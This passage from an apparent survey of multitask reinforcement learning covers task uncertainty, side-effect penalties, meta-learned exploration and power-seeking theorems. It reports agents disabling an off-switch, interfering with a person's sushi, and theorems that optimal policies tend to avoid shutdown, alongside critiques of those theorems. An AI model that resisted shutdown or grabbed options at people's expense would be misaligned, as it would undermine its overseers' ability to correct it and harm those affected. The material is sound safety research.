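F(i) is the probability of future task i, and V*_i(s) is how well the agent could do on that task starting from s. In the experiments, each future task is to reach a particular state, every state is equally likely to be the goal, and a goal N steps away is worth γ^N. The factor 1 − γ is the chance that the current task ends at any given step and the next one begins, and it is replaced by 1 when the current task ends. The researchers set β as high as they could while the agent still completed its current task. Turner and colleagues describe this method as approximately a special case of their theorem, with the current task's reward in place of the mean reward.

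A simpler method rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state, but this fails when the task requires something irreversible. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and it then loses the same bonus whether or not it also sets the kitchen on fire. The future-task bonus distinguishes these cases, because a fire rules out many more future tasks than broken eggs do.

However, the future-task bonus also encourages the agent to interfere with other people. In one of the test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. Future tasks might involve the sushi, so the agent goes out of its way to take it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues show how easily this can happen in a world with two states, where the default is to move from the first to the second and never return. The agent has an incentive to block the move if F(first) > (1 −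 γ)F(second). At γ = 0.95, it will let the move happen only if the second state is at least 20 times as valuable for future tasks as the first.

To prevent interference, they compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the imaginary agent could also have done it. The sushi would have disappeared by default, so saving it earns no credit. They prove that, in worlds without chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere.

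They tested the methods in small grid worlds, where the agent could break a vase, push a box into a corner, or trap boxes against walls while collecting coins. The table gives the average number of unwanted actions per episode when the agent computed the bonus exactly.

| Added reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Traps the box | Traps boxes in the two-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
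| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, compared with default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus was less reliable when a neural network estimated it. With the default comparison, the agent still interfered with the sushi an average of 0.05 times per episode and trapped about one box per episode in a three-coin puzzle, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

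Multitask training with late announcements includes no such comparison with a default. If some tasks involve the sushi and none penalizes taking it, a policy can raise its average return by keeping the sushi from the person.

Researchers have used the same idea to make household robots more efficient. In *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning*, Dhakal, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied robots that rearrange objects and receive one task at a time. Their planner adds the expected cost of later tasks to the cost of the current one, so the robot avoids leaving an object where it will soon be in the way. They measured improvements of 83.1 and 22.3 percent when the robot had time to prepare its surroundings before receiving a task. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) describes such preparation as "task-free" planning. A robot that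 tidies up while it waits makes later tasks easier, which goes beyond avoiding irreversible choices.

### Penalizing changes in what an agent can do

*Attainable utility preservation* uses a penalty instead of a bonus. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had in mind a factory robot whose designers notice mistakes in its reward function and correct them. The correction comes too late if the robot has already wrecked expensive equipment. They therefore give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalize actions that change how well it could pursue them. In a later form, the reward for action a in state s is

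R(s, a) − λ × average of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i(s, a) is the return the agent could get on auxiliary reward i by taking action a and then acting optimally. The penalty compares this with the return it could get by doing nothing for one step instead of taking a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, unlike the incentive in the delayed specification game, where an agent always benefits from more POWER. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, because doing so lets it pursue almost any goal better than if it were switched off. In a small world built to test this, a version that penalized only losses disabled the switch, while the full method left it alone. The full method also avoided trapping a crate, bumping into a person and two kinds of perverse behavior, so it had the best outcome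 in all five test worlds. A version that learned without a model of its surroundings failed the off-switch test because it compared actions only one step ahead and so missed most of the effect of disabling the switch.

Researchers disagree about what "doing nothing" should mean. An agent that compares its situation with one in which it never acted may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back so that it breaks as it would have anyway. *Conservative Agency* avoids this by making a new comparison at every step. Krakovna and colleagues object that an agent may then leave a door open on its way out and let the wind knock over a vase. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

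Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli used the delayed specification game to measure how well this method preserves options. They compared an agent that only pursued a goal with one that had the same goal and a penalty based on 20 random auxiliary rewards. Episodes lasted 20 steps and took place in two grid worlds. In Options, the direct route to the goal pushed a crate permanently into a corner, and in Damage, it bumped into a person pacing back and forth. The researchers then scored both agents on reward functions neither had seen. Each agent's score was the reward the new function assigned to its first ten steps, plus the best possible return from its position at step 10, as if someone had corrected it then.

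Across 1,000 random reward functions, the option-preserving agent did better on 78 percent in Options, and its average advantage over the whole set was 15.59 points. This is a modest gain, since at the discount of 0.996, one point per step forever is worth 250. In Damage it did better on only 49 percent, and the median difference was −0.03. The researchers could not explain the difference between the worlds. The agent had much larger advantages, of 472 and 495 points, on a reward function that penalized the side effect directly, though the method was designed to pass exactly those tests. When the researchers reversed that function to reward the side effect, the agent lost only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage, because it had kept the ability to do the opposite of what it had been doing.

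Neither agent trained on the game itself, where the task is hidden at first and announced later. The experiment tested whether a hand-built penalty prepares an agent for correction, not whether ordinary multitask training would teach the same caution.

The penalty can also work in much larger worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which an agent builds or removes patterns of living cells and can easily destroy others by accident. With one auxiliary reward, derived by a small network from random exploration, the agent in the most chaotic task earned 111 percent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 percent as much disruption. In another task the penalty reduced disruption by only a quarter, and in a third the agent earned less reward than the ordinary agent. The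 researchers suspect that one auxiliary reward can be enough because the same states tend to be valuable for many different goals. But they were surprised to find that four or eight auxiliary rewards worked less well than one. When they made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty during operation to address the problem of choosing λ, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. Other difficulties are harder to fix by tuning. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue that existing methods fall short of what real-world use requires. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that both future-task rewards and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. These options may overlap with other people's, as with an unbroken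 vase, but an agent can also keep its options open in ways that disadvantage other people, as with the sushi.

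## A hidden task that is never announced

In the delayed specification game, the assistant always learned its reward function eventually. Many policies are never told their task before the episode ends. If nothing such a policy observes differs from task to task, it can only aim for the best average score across tasks. But when rewards or other observations carry clues, the policy can infer its task, and it may gain by looking for those clues.

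### No clues before the end

Suppose the warehouse robot gets no order, and a supervisor scores each episode only after the robot has finished, so the robot sees no points while it works. The building works the same way on every task, and only the supervisor's scoring differs.

Write τ for the full record of an episode, P(τ) for the probability that the robot's policy produces that record, and G_i(τ) for the return that the record earns on task i. Nothing the robot observes depends on the task, so P(τ) is the same for all of them. The expected return on task i is therefore

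J_i = Σ_τ P(τ) G_i(τ)

and the average over tasks, which training raises, is

J = Σ_i p(i) Σ_τ P(τ) G_i(τ) = Σ_τ P(τ) [Σ_i p(i) G_i(τ)]

The second step only changes the order of addition. The bracket is the average return of the record τ across tasks. Since a return is a discounted sum of rewards, it is also the return of τ under the mean reward. A policy's expected return on the hidden tasks therefore equals its expected return on one known task with the mean reward. If the supervisor gives a single score at the end, the same argument works with the mean score.

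The equality holds for every policy, so training on the hidden tasks ranks policies exactly as training on the mean reward would, and on average it updates the network in the same direction. Developers could replace a thousand hidden tasks with one known task that uses the mean reward, without changing which behavior training favors. The replacement involves no uncertainty about the task, so the uncertainty in the original cannot have created any option value.

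Uncertainty can still lead the robot to compromise, such as by leaving the parcel on the hall table when that scores better on average than guessing a room. The robot may also have other reasons to wait or to protect things. For example, some tasks may reward an intact vase, which raises the vase's value in the mean reward. But those reasons would also apply to a told policy with the same reward.

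The proof relies on training for the plain average of returns across tasks. If developers trained for the highest return on the worst task instead, a robot with two locking doors and no table should pick a room at random. Its expected return would then be 0.5 on each task, rather than 1 on one and 0 on the other, but it would still gain nothing by waiting.

### Clues in the rewards

Now suppose the robot can see points as they register. Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, give a formal model of this situation. A *reward-mixing Markov decision process* has a set of states, a set of actions, fixed probabilities for the starting state and for how each action changes the state, and M possible reward functions with weights w_1 to w_M. At the start of each episode, chance selects reward function m with probability w_m. The policy never learns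 which one it got, but it sees every reward it earns and can base its actions on the whole history. Over an episode of H steps, it should maximize

Σ_m w_m E_m[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H]

where E_m is the average when reward function m applies. This is the familiar multitask objective. The proof above no longer works, however, because the policy's observations, and therefore its later actions, now depend on the task.

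For example, suppose the robot delivers several parcels per episode to bench A or bench B, and each bench is equally likely to be the right one for that episode. An unreliable scanner registers a point for 80 percent of deliveries to the right bench and 20 percent of deliveries to the wrong one. The mean reward is 0.5 for either bench, so a policy based only on mean rewards has no basis for choosing and earns 0.5 per delivery. A policy that returns to the same bench after a point and switches after a miss also earns 0.5 on its first delivery, but 0.68 on its second.

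It does better because rewards within an episode are correlated. Two deliveries to bench A both register with probability 0.34, the average of 0.8² and 0.2², whereas two independent events with probability 0.5 would both occur with probability 0.25. The difference, 0.09, is the square of half the gap between 0.8 and 0.2. Kwon and colleagues use this relationship to recover two equally likely reward functions from averages and correlations. Some pairs of actions can never occur in the same episode, so their correlation stays unknown, but the algorithm still finds a nearly optimal policy. The number of episodes it needs grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this.

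The problem becomes much harder with more reward functions. In *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) give an algorithm for any number M of reward functions. With S states and A actions, the number of episodes it needs grows roughly as (SA)^d, where d is the smaller of 2M − 1 and the episode length H. They also prove that in the worst case the exponent must grow at least in proportion to the square root of M. Related tasks may be far easier than the worst case. Their results also cover episodes that are too short for the policy to identify its task, such as a brief visit to a website whose users have different tastes. Finding a good policy can take fewer episodes than determining the reward functions.

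### Acting on an updated belief

As with other hidden tasks, the best policy in a reward-mixing process depends on the belief b(i), the current probability of each task i. In the scanner example, a first point at bench A raises the probability that A is the right bench from 0.5 to 0.8. A second point raises it to 0.94, while a miss instead returns it to 0.5.

Beck and colleagues explain how to turn this into an ordinary decision problem by making the belief part of the state. The result is a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, in which the reward for action a in state s is

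R⁺(s, b, a) = Σ b(i) R_i(s, a)

This is the mean reward again, but with the current belief in place of the original task probabilities. The best achievable return is then

V(s, b) = max_a { R⁺(s, b, a) + γ E[V(s′, b′)] }

where s′ and b′ are the next state and the next belief. A policy that achieves this return is *Bayes-optimal*.

Option value comes from the last term. An action that is likely to change the belief lets the policy choose later actions based on what it learns, and the gain is the same kind of gap between E[max] and max E as in the two-room example. An action that destroys options lowers V(s′, b′) for the beliefs under which the policy would have used them. If no observation gives information about the task, b′ always equals b, and the policy again maximizes the mean reward.

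Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. If its first few episodes don't count, it should search the drawers and pantry thoroughly before cooking anything. But if every minute counts, it may do better to look for ingredients while water boils and settle for a worse knife.

Computing such a policy exactly is impractical except in the simplest problems, because the belief can be a distribution over a huge range of possible tasks. Developers therefore usually train a network with memory on many tasks to approximate the policy.

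### Searching a semicircle

Beck and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that starts at the center of a circle and has to reach a goal somewhere on the edge. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) uses a semicircle of radius 1 and gives a reward only within 0.2 of the goal. For simplicity, suppose the agent senses the goal only when it arrives.

A told policy walks straight to the goal, a distance of 1. An untold policy can walk to one end of the arc and follow it until it reaches the goal. If every point is equally likely, it covers half of the arc on average. The arc has length π, so the average distance is

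1 + π/2 ≈ 2.57

Not knowing the goal's location adds 1.57 to the distance the robot travels, so it should accept a detour of up to that length, on average, to read a sign that gives the location. If the goal stays in the same place for several episodes and the robot remembers it, the search adds 1.57 only once.

The robot's best plan in this example depends heavily on the clue. Suppose the robot senses nothing, and a supervisor later deducts the square of its distance from the goal. By the mean-reward proof, it gets the best average score by stopping at the average of all the possible goal positions, even though the goal is never there. That point is about 0.64 units from the center along the middle line.

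The robot gathers information by walking around the edge. A wrong turn only wastes time, so the robot has no options to protect.

Dorfman and colleagues trained a policy on the logs of ordinary agents, each of which had learned to find one particular goal. Although the agents in the logs mostly went directly to a goal, the trained policy swept the semicircle in its first episode and went directly to the goal in its second. But if each agent visits only the area around its own goal, the logs fit two tasks with one goal each just as well as one task with two goals. When tasks differ only in their rewards, the researchers resolve this ambiguity by rescoring each log with the other tasks' reward functions.

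*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) uses a different method. The policy picks one task at random from its current belief, acts for an episode as if that were the true task, and then updates the belief. On the semicircle, it walks straight to a guessed goal and starts again from the center after a miss. With nine evenly spaced possible goals, including one at each end, sweeping the arc still takes about 2.57 units on average. Guessing takes an average of four wrong round trips plus the final trip, or 9 units. An observer who watched a single episode could mistake this policy for one that had been told the wrong task, even though it is keeping track of its uncertainty.

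### Networks that learn the best strategy

Earlier theoretical work had argued that a network with memory, trained to the optimum on a distribution of tasks, must be Bayes-optimal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on 14 problems simple enough to solve exactly. In ten, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were *two-armed bandits*, in which the network repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The bandits are the closest match to a hidden task because only the rewards differ between episodes.

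Each episode lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten networks on each problem and compared them with the exact Bayesian solution over 500 episodes. They measured the difference in predicted probabilities for the sequences and in total reward for the slot machines, where several policies can be equally good. The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the exact solution. Separate runs differed early in training but converged to the same behavior.

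Mikulik and colleagues also trained a second network to translate the internal states of one agent into those of the other, and checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. The exact Bayesian agent could reproduce the trained networks well, but the reverse was not always true. They suspect that the trained networks store more than they need. For a biased coin, only the number of heads and tails matters, but a network may also keep track of their order.

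These results apply when the network can represent the best policy and training converges to it. Mikulik and colleagues caution that one or both conditions may fail on harder problems.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, examined when the incentive disappears. They adapted a three-billion-parameter language model to play three slot machines and to cross a grid with holes and a hidden goal. They rewarded it only for winning, not for exploring, and varied the average number of episodes before the machines or the grid changed. In the table, random play scores 0 and a player with full information scores 1.

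| Average episodes before a change | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

When the task changed after every episode, information from one episode was useless in the next, and the model did no better than random play. Limiting the model's memory had a similar effect. On the slot machines, the score fell to −0.05 when the model had access to only the last 32 tokens, the small units that make up its history. On the grid, where episodes are longer, the score had already dropped to 0.12 at 256 tokens.

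Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to disappear if training counted only the reward from the current episode, since a discovery would then bring no reward for its later use. On the grid, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41, but on the slot machines it hardly changed, which did not fit the theory. They found that the model acted almost randomly when it had little experience and became more consistent as it learned. It therefore tried different machines, and benefited from what it found, without any reward for gathering information. A policy that appears to be investigating its task may only be acting randomly because it has little experience.

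### Why training can miss the best strategy

Training often fails to find a good search strategy even when the network could represent one. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem. The policy gets no reward for gathering information until it knows how to use it, and it can't learn to use information it never gathers. For example, a robot cook has no incentive to find the ingredients until it can cook with them, but it can't practice cooking until it has found them.

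In one of their tests, a sign behind a barrier names a color, and the agent has to collect the object of that color. The right object earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1 point, so an agent that picks the right object with probability u earns 2u − 1 on average. There are three possible colors, so an untrained agent is right about a third of the time, whether or not it has seen the sign. Its expected score is −1/3, and it does better by touching nothing. Reading the sign becomes useful only when the agent then picks the right object more than half the time, but to learn to do that, it has to keep reading the sign and picking up objects while it is still losing points.

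All the methods that trained exploration and task performance together got stuck. Their agents did not learn to read the sign, avoided every object and scored close to zero, which is the best mean reward an agent can get without reading the sign. The agents never tried to find out more, so they were not delaying their choice until they knew more, although their behavior could easily be mistaken for that kind of caution.

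Other tests gave similar results. In one, the agent had an episode to explore a grid before it had to reach a goal quickly. Four colored buses each led near a different goal, and their destinations changed from problem to problem. In one version, a map showed all the destinations. Two of the standard methods ended up scoring the same as an agent that never explored and walked to the goal. A third, VariBAD, which learns an approximate belief and trains the policy to act on it, reached the same score more slowly. In a cooking test, one standard method only sometimes checked the fridges and scored 3.8 times less than DREAM, the researchers' own method.

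DREAM avoids this circular problem by labelling each task during training, so the system learns to use information before it learns to find it. One part of the system learns to solve each task given its label, with a penalty for relying on irrelevant details. A second part then learns to explore in whatever way recovers the information that the first part used. An agent trained with DREAM read the sign, consulted the map and ignored buses that led nowhere useful. The method needs labels during training, however, and Beck and colleagues note that it may do poorly when the agent has too little time to explore before its score counts.

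The difficulty is greater when exploring also reduces reward. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that leading methods which maximize total reward over a series of episodes get stuck without exploring if they must sacrifice reward in the early episodes. Sparse rewards also make training harder. The developers of the guessing method from the semicircle example trained it with a reward at every distance from the goal because they considered training on sparse rewards extremely difficult. In *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020), VariBAD took several attempts to find the goal on the semicircle and did not cover all the possible locations equally well. The paper's own method, HyperX, searched more systematically. As Beck and colleagues explain, HyperX adds a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of state and belief, then reduces it to zero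 so that the final policy is optimized only for the real reward.

Training can avoid these failures. Beck and colleagues cite one large project in which agents learned complicated exploration strategies from reward alone, given a great deal of experience and a carefully ordered series of tasks. But a trained policy may lack a useful form of hedging simply because training never got past the stage at which hedging reduced reward.

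### Language models with several attempts

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to language models that act as agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning runs each attempt at a task separately, so an attempt earns no credit for information that would help with the next one. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a four-billion-parameter model up to three attempts in a row at the same task. After each failure the model wrote a reflection, and it could read its earlier attempts and reflections when it tried again. Training gave early attempts some credit for later success.

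Compared with ordinary training on the same number of attempts, this raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. The model's behavior also stayed more varied. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a similar effect in a maze where the model sees only its immediate surroundings. After failed attempts, a model trained across episodes visited more new places than one trained on single episodes, although no one had told it to reflect or try something different.

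Both sets of experiments are more like the search for the nurse than a hidden reward function. The goal of clearing the board or leaving the maze is known, but the model lacks facts about how to reach it. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the improvement must come from learning from mistakes rather than uncovering hidden information. A language model that is uncertain how its answer will be scored faces a different problem, particularly if it submits one answer and sees no score.

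The more later attempts count, the stronger the incentive to explore. Jiang and colleagues used a discount of 0.6 between attempts, so success on the second try was worth 60 percent as much as on the first, and success on the third 36 percent as much. With a discount of zero, each attempt would earn credit only for its own result, and a model would have no reason to use one to gather information for the next. It might still try different things when unsure, as the slot-machine players did.

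## A policy that is told its task

Developers of multitask systems usually specify the task at the start of each episode, so the policy doesn't have to search for clues about it. If the network is large enough, the policy's best behavior on each task then depends on that task alone. The policy may still keep options open, but for reasons other than uncertainty about the task.

### One problem for each task

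A told policy can follow a different rule on each task. Corrado and colleagues write such a policy as π(a | s, i), the probability of taking action a in state s on task i. Call the rule for task i π_i. The average return is then

J = Σ p(i) J_i(π_i)

Changing π_1 affects only the return on task 1, so the policy can maximize each term separately. Its highest possible average return is Σ p(i) max J_i, where each maximum is over all the rules it could follow on task i.

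When a policy is told its task, the task probabilities no longer affect what it should do. Suppose seven in ten warehouse orders are to carry a crate and one in a hundred is to clear an aisle. A robot told to clear the aisle should act as it would if that were its only task. A robot that isn't told its task might neglect the aisle, because the gain on crates outweighs the loss.

This separation assumes that the network can represent all the rules and that training succeeds in learning them. In a small network, gradients from different tasks can still conflict despite the label. Corrado and colleagues consider cases where limited capacity or conflicting objectives prevent a policy from reaching its target on every task. They then spread the shortfall across tasks as evenly as possible, so performance on one task can still be reduced to improve another.

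An untold policy must start every task with the same rule, and can change its behavior only in response to what it observes. The most it can earn on average is max Σ p(i) J_i. The advantage of being told is therefore

gap = Σ p(i) max J_i − max Σ p(i) J_i

The value of being told the task is again the difference between E[max] and max E, but the maximum is now over whole policies instead of single actions. It is zero only if one policy that isn't told the task is optimal on every task that can come up.

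In the two-room example, a told robot enters the right room at once and earns 1. Without an announcement, an untold robot earns p, the probability of the likelier task, so the gap is 1 − p. If an announcement comes with probability q and waiting for it costs c, the untold robot earns either p or p + q(1 − p) − c, whichever is larger. When waiting is worthwhile, the gap is

(1 − q)(1 − p) + c

The first term is the chance that no announcement comes and the robot guesses wrong, and the second is the penalty for waiting. The results below are for even odds and c = 0.1.

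| Chance of an announcement (q) | Told robot | Best untold robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Even when the announcement is certain, a gap of 0.1 remains, because the untold robot has to wait for it and the told robot doesn't. A compromise can also narrow the gap. If the robot can leave the parcel on a hall table for a score of 0.8 on either task, the gap without any announcement falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

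### Labels, goals and sentences

According to Hoppmann and Scholz, most multitask algorithms identify the task with a one-hot code. In *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a typical example, one policy learns several robot-arm tasks and receives the code along with its other observations. Some networks also have a separate output layer, or *head*, for each task. The shared layers process the robot's observations, and the head for the current task outputs the action.

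A one-hot code contains no information about how similar tasks are. Room 12 and room 13 may be next door to each other, but their codes are as different as those of any other two rooms. A goal input, such as a room's coordinates, lets the network use what it has learned about reaching one room when it heads for a nearby one.

Developers can build the same idea into a *goal-conditioned value function*, V(s, g), which estimates the return the policy can expect from state s when its goal is g. One network learns the values for all the goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* cites 2015 work by Schaul and colleagues, who learned regularities across such values, as a sign that some states are valuable for many different goals. A policy that is told its goal doesn't need to know which states those are, because it needs only the values for that goal.

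Language can describe tasks that have no coordinates. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* (2025) presents a system that receives its tasks this way. A sentence identifies the task as well as a code does only if it fits just one task.

The formula for the gap compares the best possible policies, but experiments measure trained ones. For example, Rentschler and Roberts's slot-machine player performed well below a player with full information, even when the machines stayed the same for many episodes.

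*Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests the effect of the label itself in team combat games with several kinds of mission. The agents use their observations to predict which class of episode they are in, and feed that prediction to their policies. Adding the class as a one-hot code improved performance, and a richer learned representation improved it further. Since the prediction adds no information beyond the agents' observations, the improvement suggests that a clear, consistent label can make a task easier to learn even when the policy could identify the task without it, a benefit that the formula for the gap leaves out.

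### Reasons for flexibility that remain

A task label specifies what counts as success, but the policy may still lack facts about the world. In *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, the policy had the task label but could not solve some tasks from camera images alone, so it also received a *knowledge graph*, a structured record of objects and how they relate.

Suppose the robot has an order to take a parcel to room B. Parked carts block the direct passage 30 percent of the time, and the passage is too narrow to turn around in. A longer route reduces the reward by 0.1 but leads to a landing with two doors into the room. Carts block each door 30 percent of the time, independently of the other, and the robot can see on arrival which doors are clear. The direct passage gives an average reward of 0.7. On the longer route, both doors are blocked only 9 percent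 of the time, so the average reward is 0.91 − 0.1 = 0.81, and the robot should take that route. Like the robot looking for the nurse, it knows its task but lacks a fact about the building, so it keeps two doors available.

A policy that is told its task also gathers whatever that task requires. A robot told to move a heavy crate should charge first if its battery is low, and it should do the same before moving a heavy pallet. It may therefore visit the charger on most of its tasks, but each time it charges because the current task needs the power.

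Some means are useful for almost any goal. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* models an agent's position as the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery gives the probability of each possible outcome. Suppose one position offers every lottery that another does, with room to improve on each of them in any direction. Tarsney proves that every agent that maximizes expected utility will prefer the first position, unless it values all outcomes equally. More money, energy or computing power can come close to putting an agent in such a position. Free information has a weaker effect. It never shrinks the set of lotteries, because the agent can always ignore it.

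These results apply to an agent with no uncertainty about its goal, so training on many clearly labeled tasks can still produce a policy that acquires resources and learns about its surroundings.

### Three rooms and a corridor

A robot starts in a hall. Room A opens off the hall, while rooms B and C are at the far end of a corridor. Every door locks behind the robot. The three rooms are equally likely to be the goal, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right one, minus a small penalty for any delay.

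The table shows the best reward available from each place once the robot knows its goal, leaving out the cost of delay.

| Robot's position | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Room A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

A policy that is told its goal uses only the column for that goal. With goal A, it goes straight into room A. With goal B or C, it enters the corridor, walks to the end and opens the right door. It therefore enters the corridor on two of the three tasks, and it never waits there. With goal B, the robot gains nothing from also being able to reach room C.

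The last column matters to a policy that will learn its goal later. Suppose an announcement comes with probability 0.5, and waiting for it costs 0.1. A robot that guesses at once is right a third of the time. If it waits in the hall, its expected reward is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3 − 0.1 ≈ 0.57

Now suppose the robot can hear the announcement only at the end of the corridor. It can still reach two of the three rooms from there, so waiting at that point earns

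0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 − 0.1 = 0.40

This is still better than the 0.33 it would get by guessing, so the robot that isn't told its goal should enter the corridor in every episode, even when the goal turns out to be room A. It should then stop between the two doors and listen.

Both policies often enter the corridor, from which two rooms are within reach, so a count of visits might not distinguish them. The told policy enters because the corridor is on the way to its goal, while the untold policy enters because its goal is still unknown and the corridor keeps both rooms within reach. A step can be useful for most tasks without being useful because the task is unknown. When the parcel belongs in room A, only the untold policy enters the corridor, so this goal separates the two cases. A pause at the far end is also evidence of uncertainty, though the uncertainty might be about something other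 than the goal.

The step that is useful on most tasks can even be the wrong one for a policy that doesn't yet know its task. In an appendix, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives an example with two possible first steps and three possible final states. The first step leads to a place from which the agent can reach all three final states. The second leads more directly to two of them and rules out the third. If each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, the first place has a POWER of 3/4 and the second has 2/3. (POWER is the measure of how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over reward functions.)

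An agent that knows its rewards and cares almost equally about early and late ones should go to the more powerful place first only when the third final state is best, which is true for a third of reward functions. For the other two-thirds, that route is a detour. But if the same agent learned its rewards only after its first step, it should always go to the more powerful place first.

### Counting reward functions

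The corridor is a small example of the main result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three rooms, and a robot that knows its rewards goes to the room worth 3. That room is A in two of the six cases. In the other four it is B or C, so the robot enters the corridor.

The proof pairs up reward functions. For any order in which room A is best, swapping the rewards of rooms A and B makes room B best, so the corridor becomes the right choice. Different starting orders produce different partners, so at least as many orders favor the corridor as favor room A. Room C adds more orders that favor the corridor.

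The general theorem compares two actions under two conditions. First, everything the agent could do after the second action must match something it could do after the first, once certain pairs of states are swapped. In the example, swapping rooms A and B turns "go to room A and stay there" into "go to room B and stay there". The formal condition also depends on when the agent visits each state, so a nearby room is not equivalent to a distant one unless rewards depend only on where the agent ends up. Second, the agent must have no other way to reach the states that the two actions lead to. The first action is then optimal for at least as many shuffles of any reward function as the second. If the first action also offers something extra that is best under some reward function, then it is optimal for more shuffles than the second for at least one reward function.

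The agent knows its reward function in every shuffle. The uncertainty is that of someone trying to predict what an agent with an unfamiliar reward function will do. The paper states explicitly that its results don't depend on uncertainty about the reward and that they also apply when all the probability is on one known function. In that case, the theorem compares that function with its own shuffles.

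A related theorem shows that agents that maximize only their average reward in the very long run tend not to end up in any particular state they can never leave. Models often represent shutdown as a single state of this kind, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. In the paper's example from the video game Pac-Man, moving left would get the player killed and end the game in one fixed state, while moving in other directions keeps thousands of possibilities available. It is therefore better not to go left for most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

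The theorem counts every shuffle equally, whereas multitask training weights each task by its probability. The paper acknowledges that developers may be more likely to choose some reward functions than others. If nine in ten orders name room A, a policy that is told its task enters the corridor in only a tenth of episodes, even though it would do so for two of the three possible goals. We therefore need the task distribution as well as the floor plan to predict how often training reinforces entering the corridor.

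### What the theorem predicts about an agent

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes two ways to read the word "most". On an internal reading, it describes how a particular agent will behave. But an agent acts on the probabilities it assigns to reward functions, and these already reflect its uncertainty. Shuffles it gives no weight don't affect its choice. On an external reading, "most" describes how easily the designers or the environment could have produced an agent with different rewards. This could help us predict how future systems will behave, but only if we have reason to think designers might easily have ended up with something like a shuffled reward function.

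In a newer paper, Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. The agent shuts itself down. If its values were swapped so that a state in the right-hand room was worth 3 and shutdown only 1, it would go to that state instead, but it still shuts down because it maximizes the values it actually has. Similarly, a robot with an order for room A should go to room A, even though the corridor would be better for most of the orders it might have received.

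The 2024 paper makes the point with a moral example. Someone meets an old lady and can help, mug, insult or murder her. If the true moral values of these four acts were shuffled among them, helping her would not be the best choice under most shuffles, but that gives us no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to harm her.

Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If agents really would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as roughly equivalent to shutdown,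 we can't conclude that they would avoid shutdown merely because the model represents it as one state.

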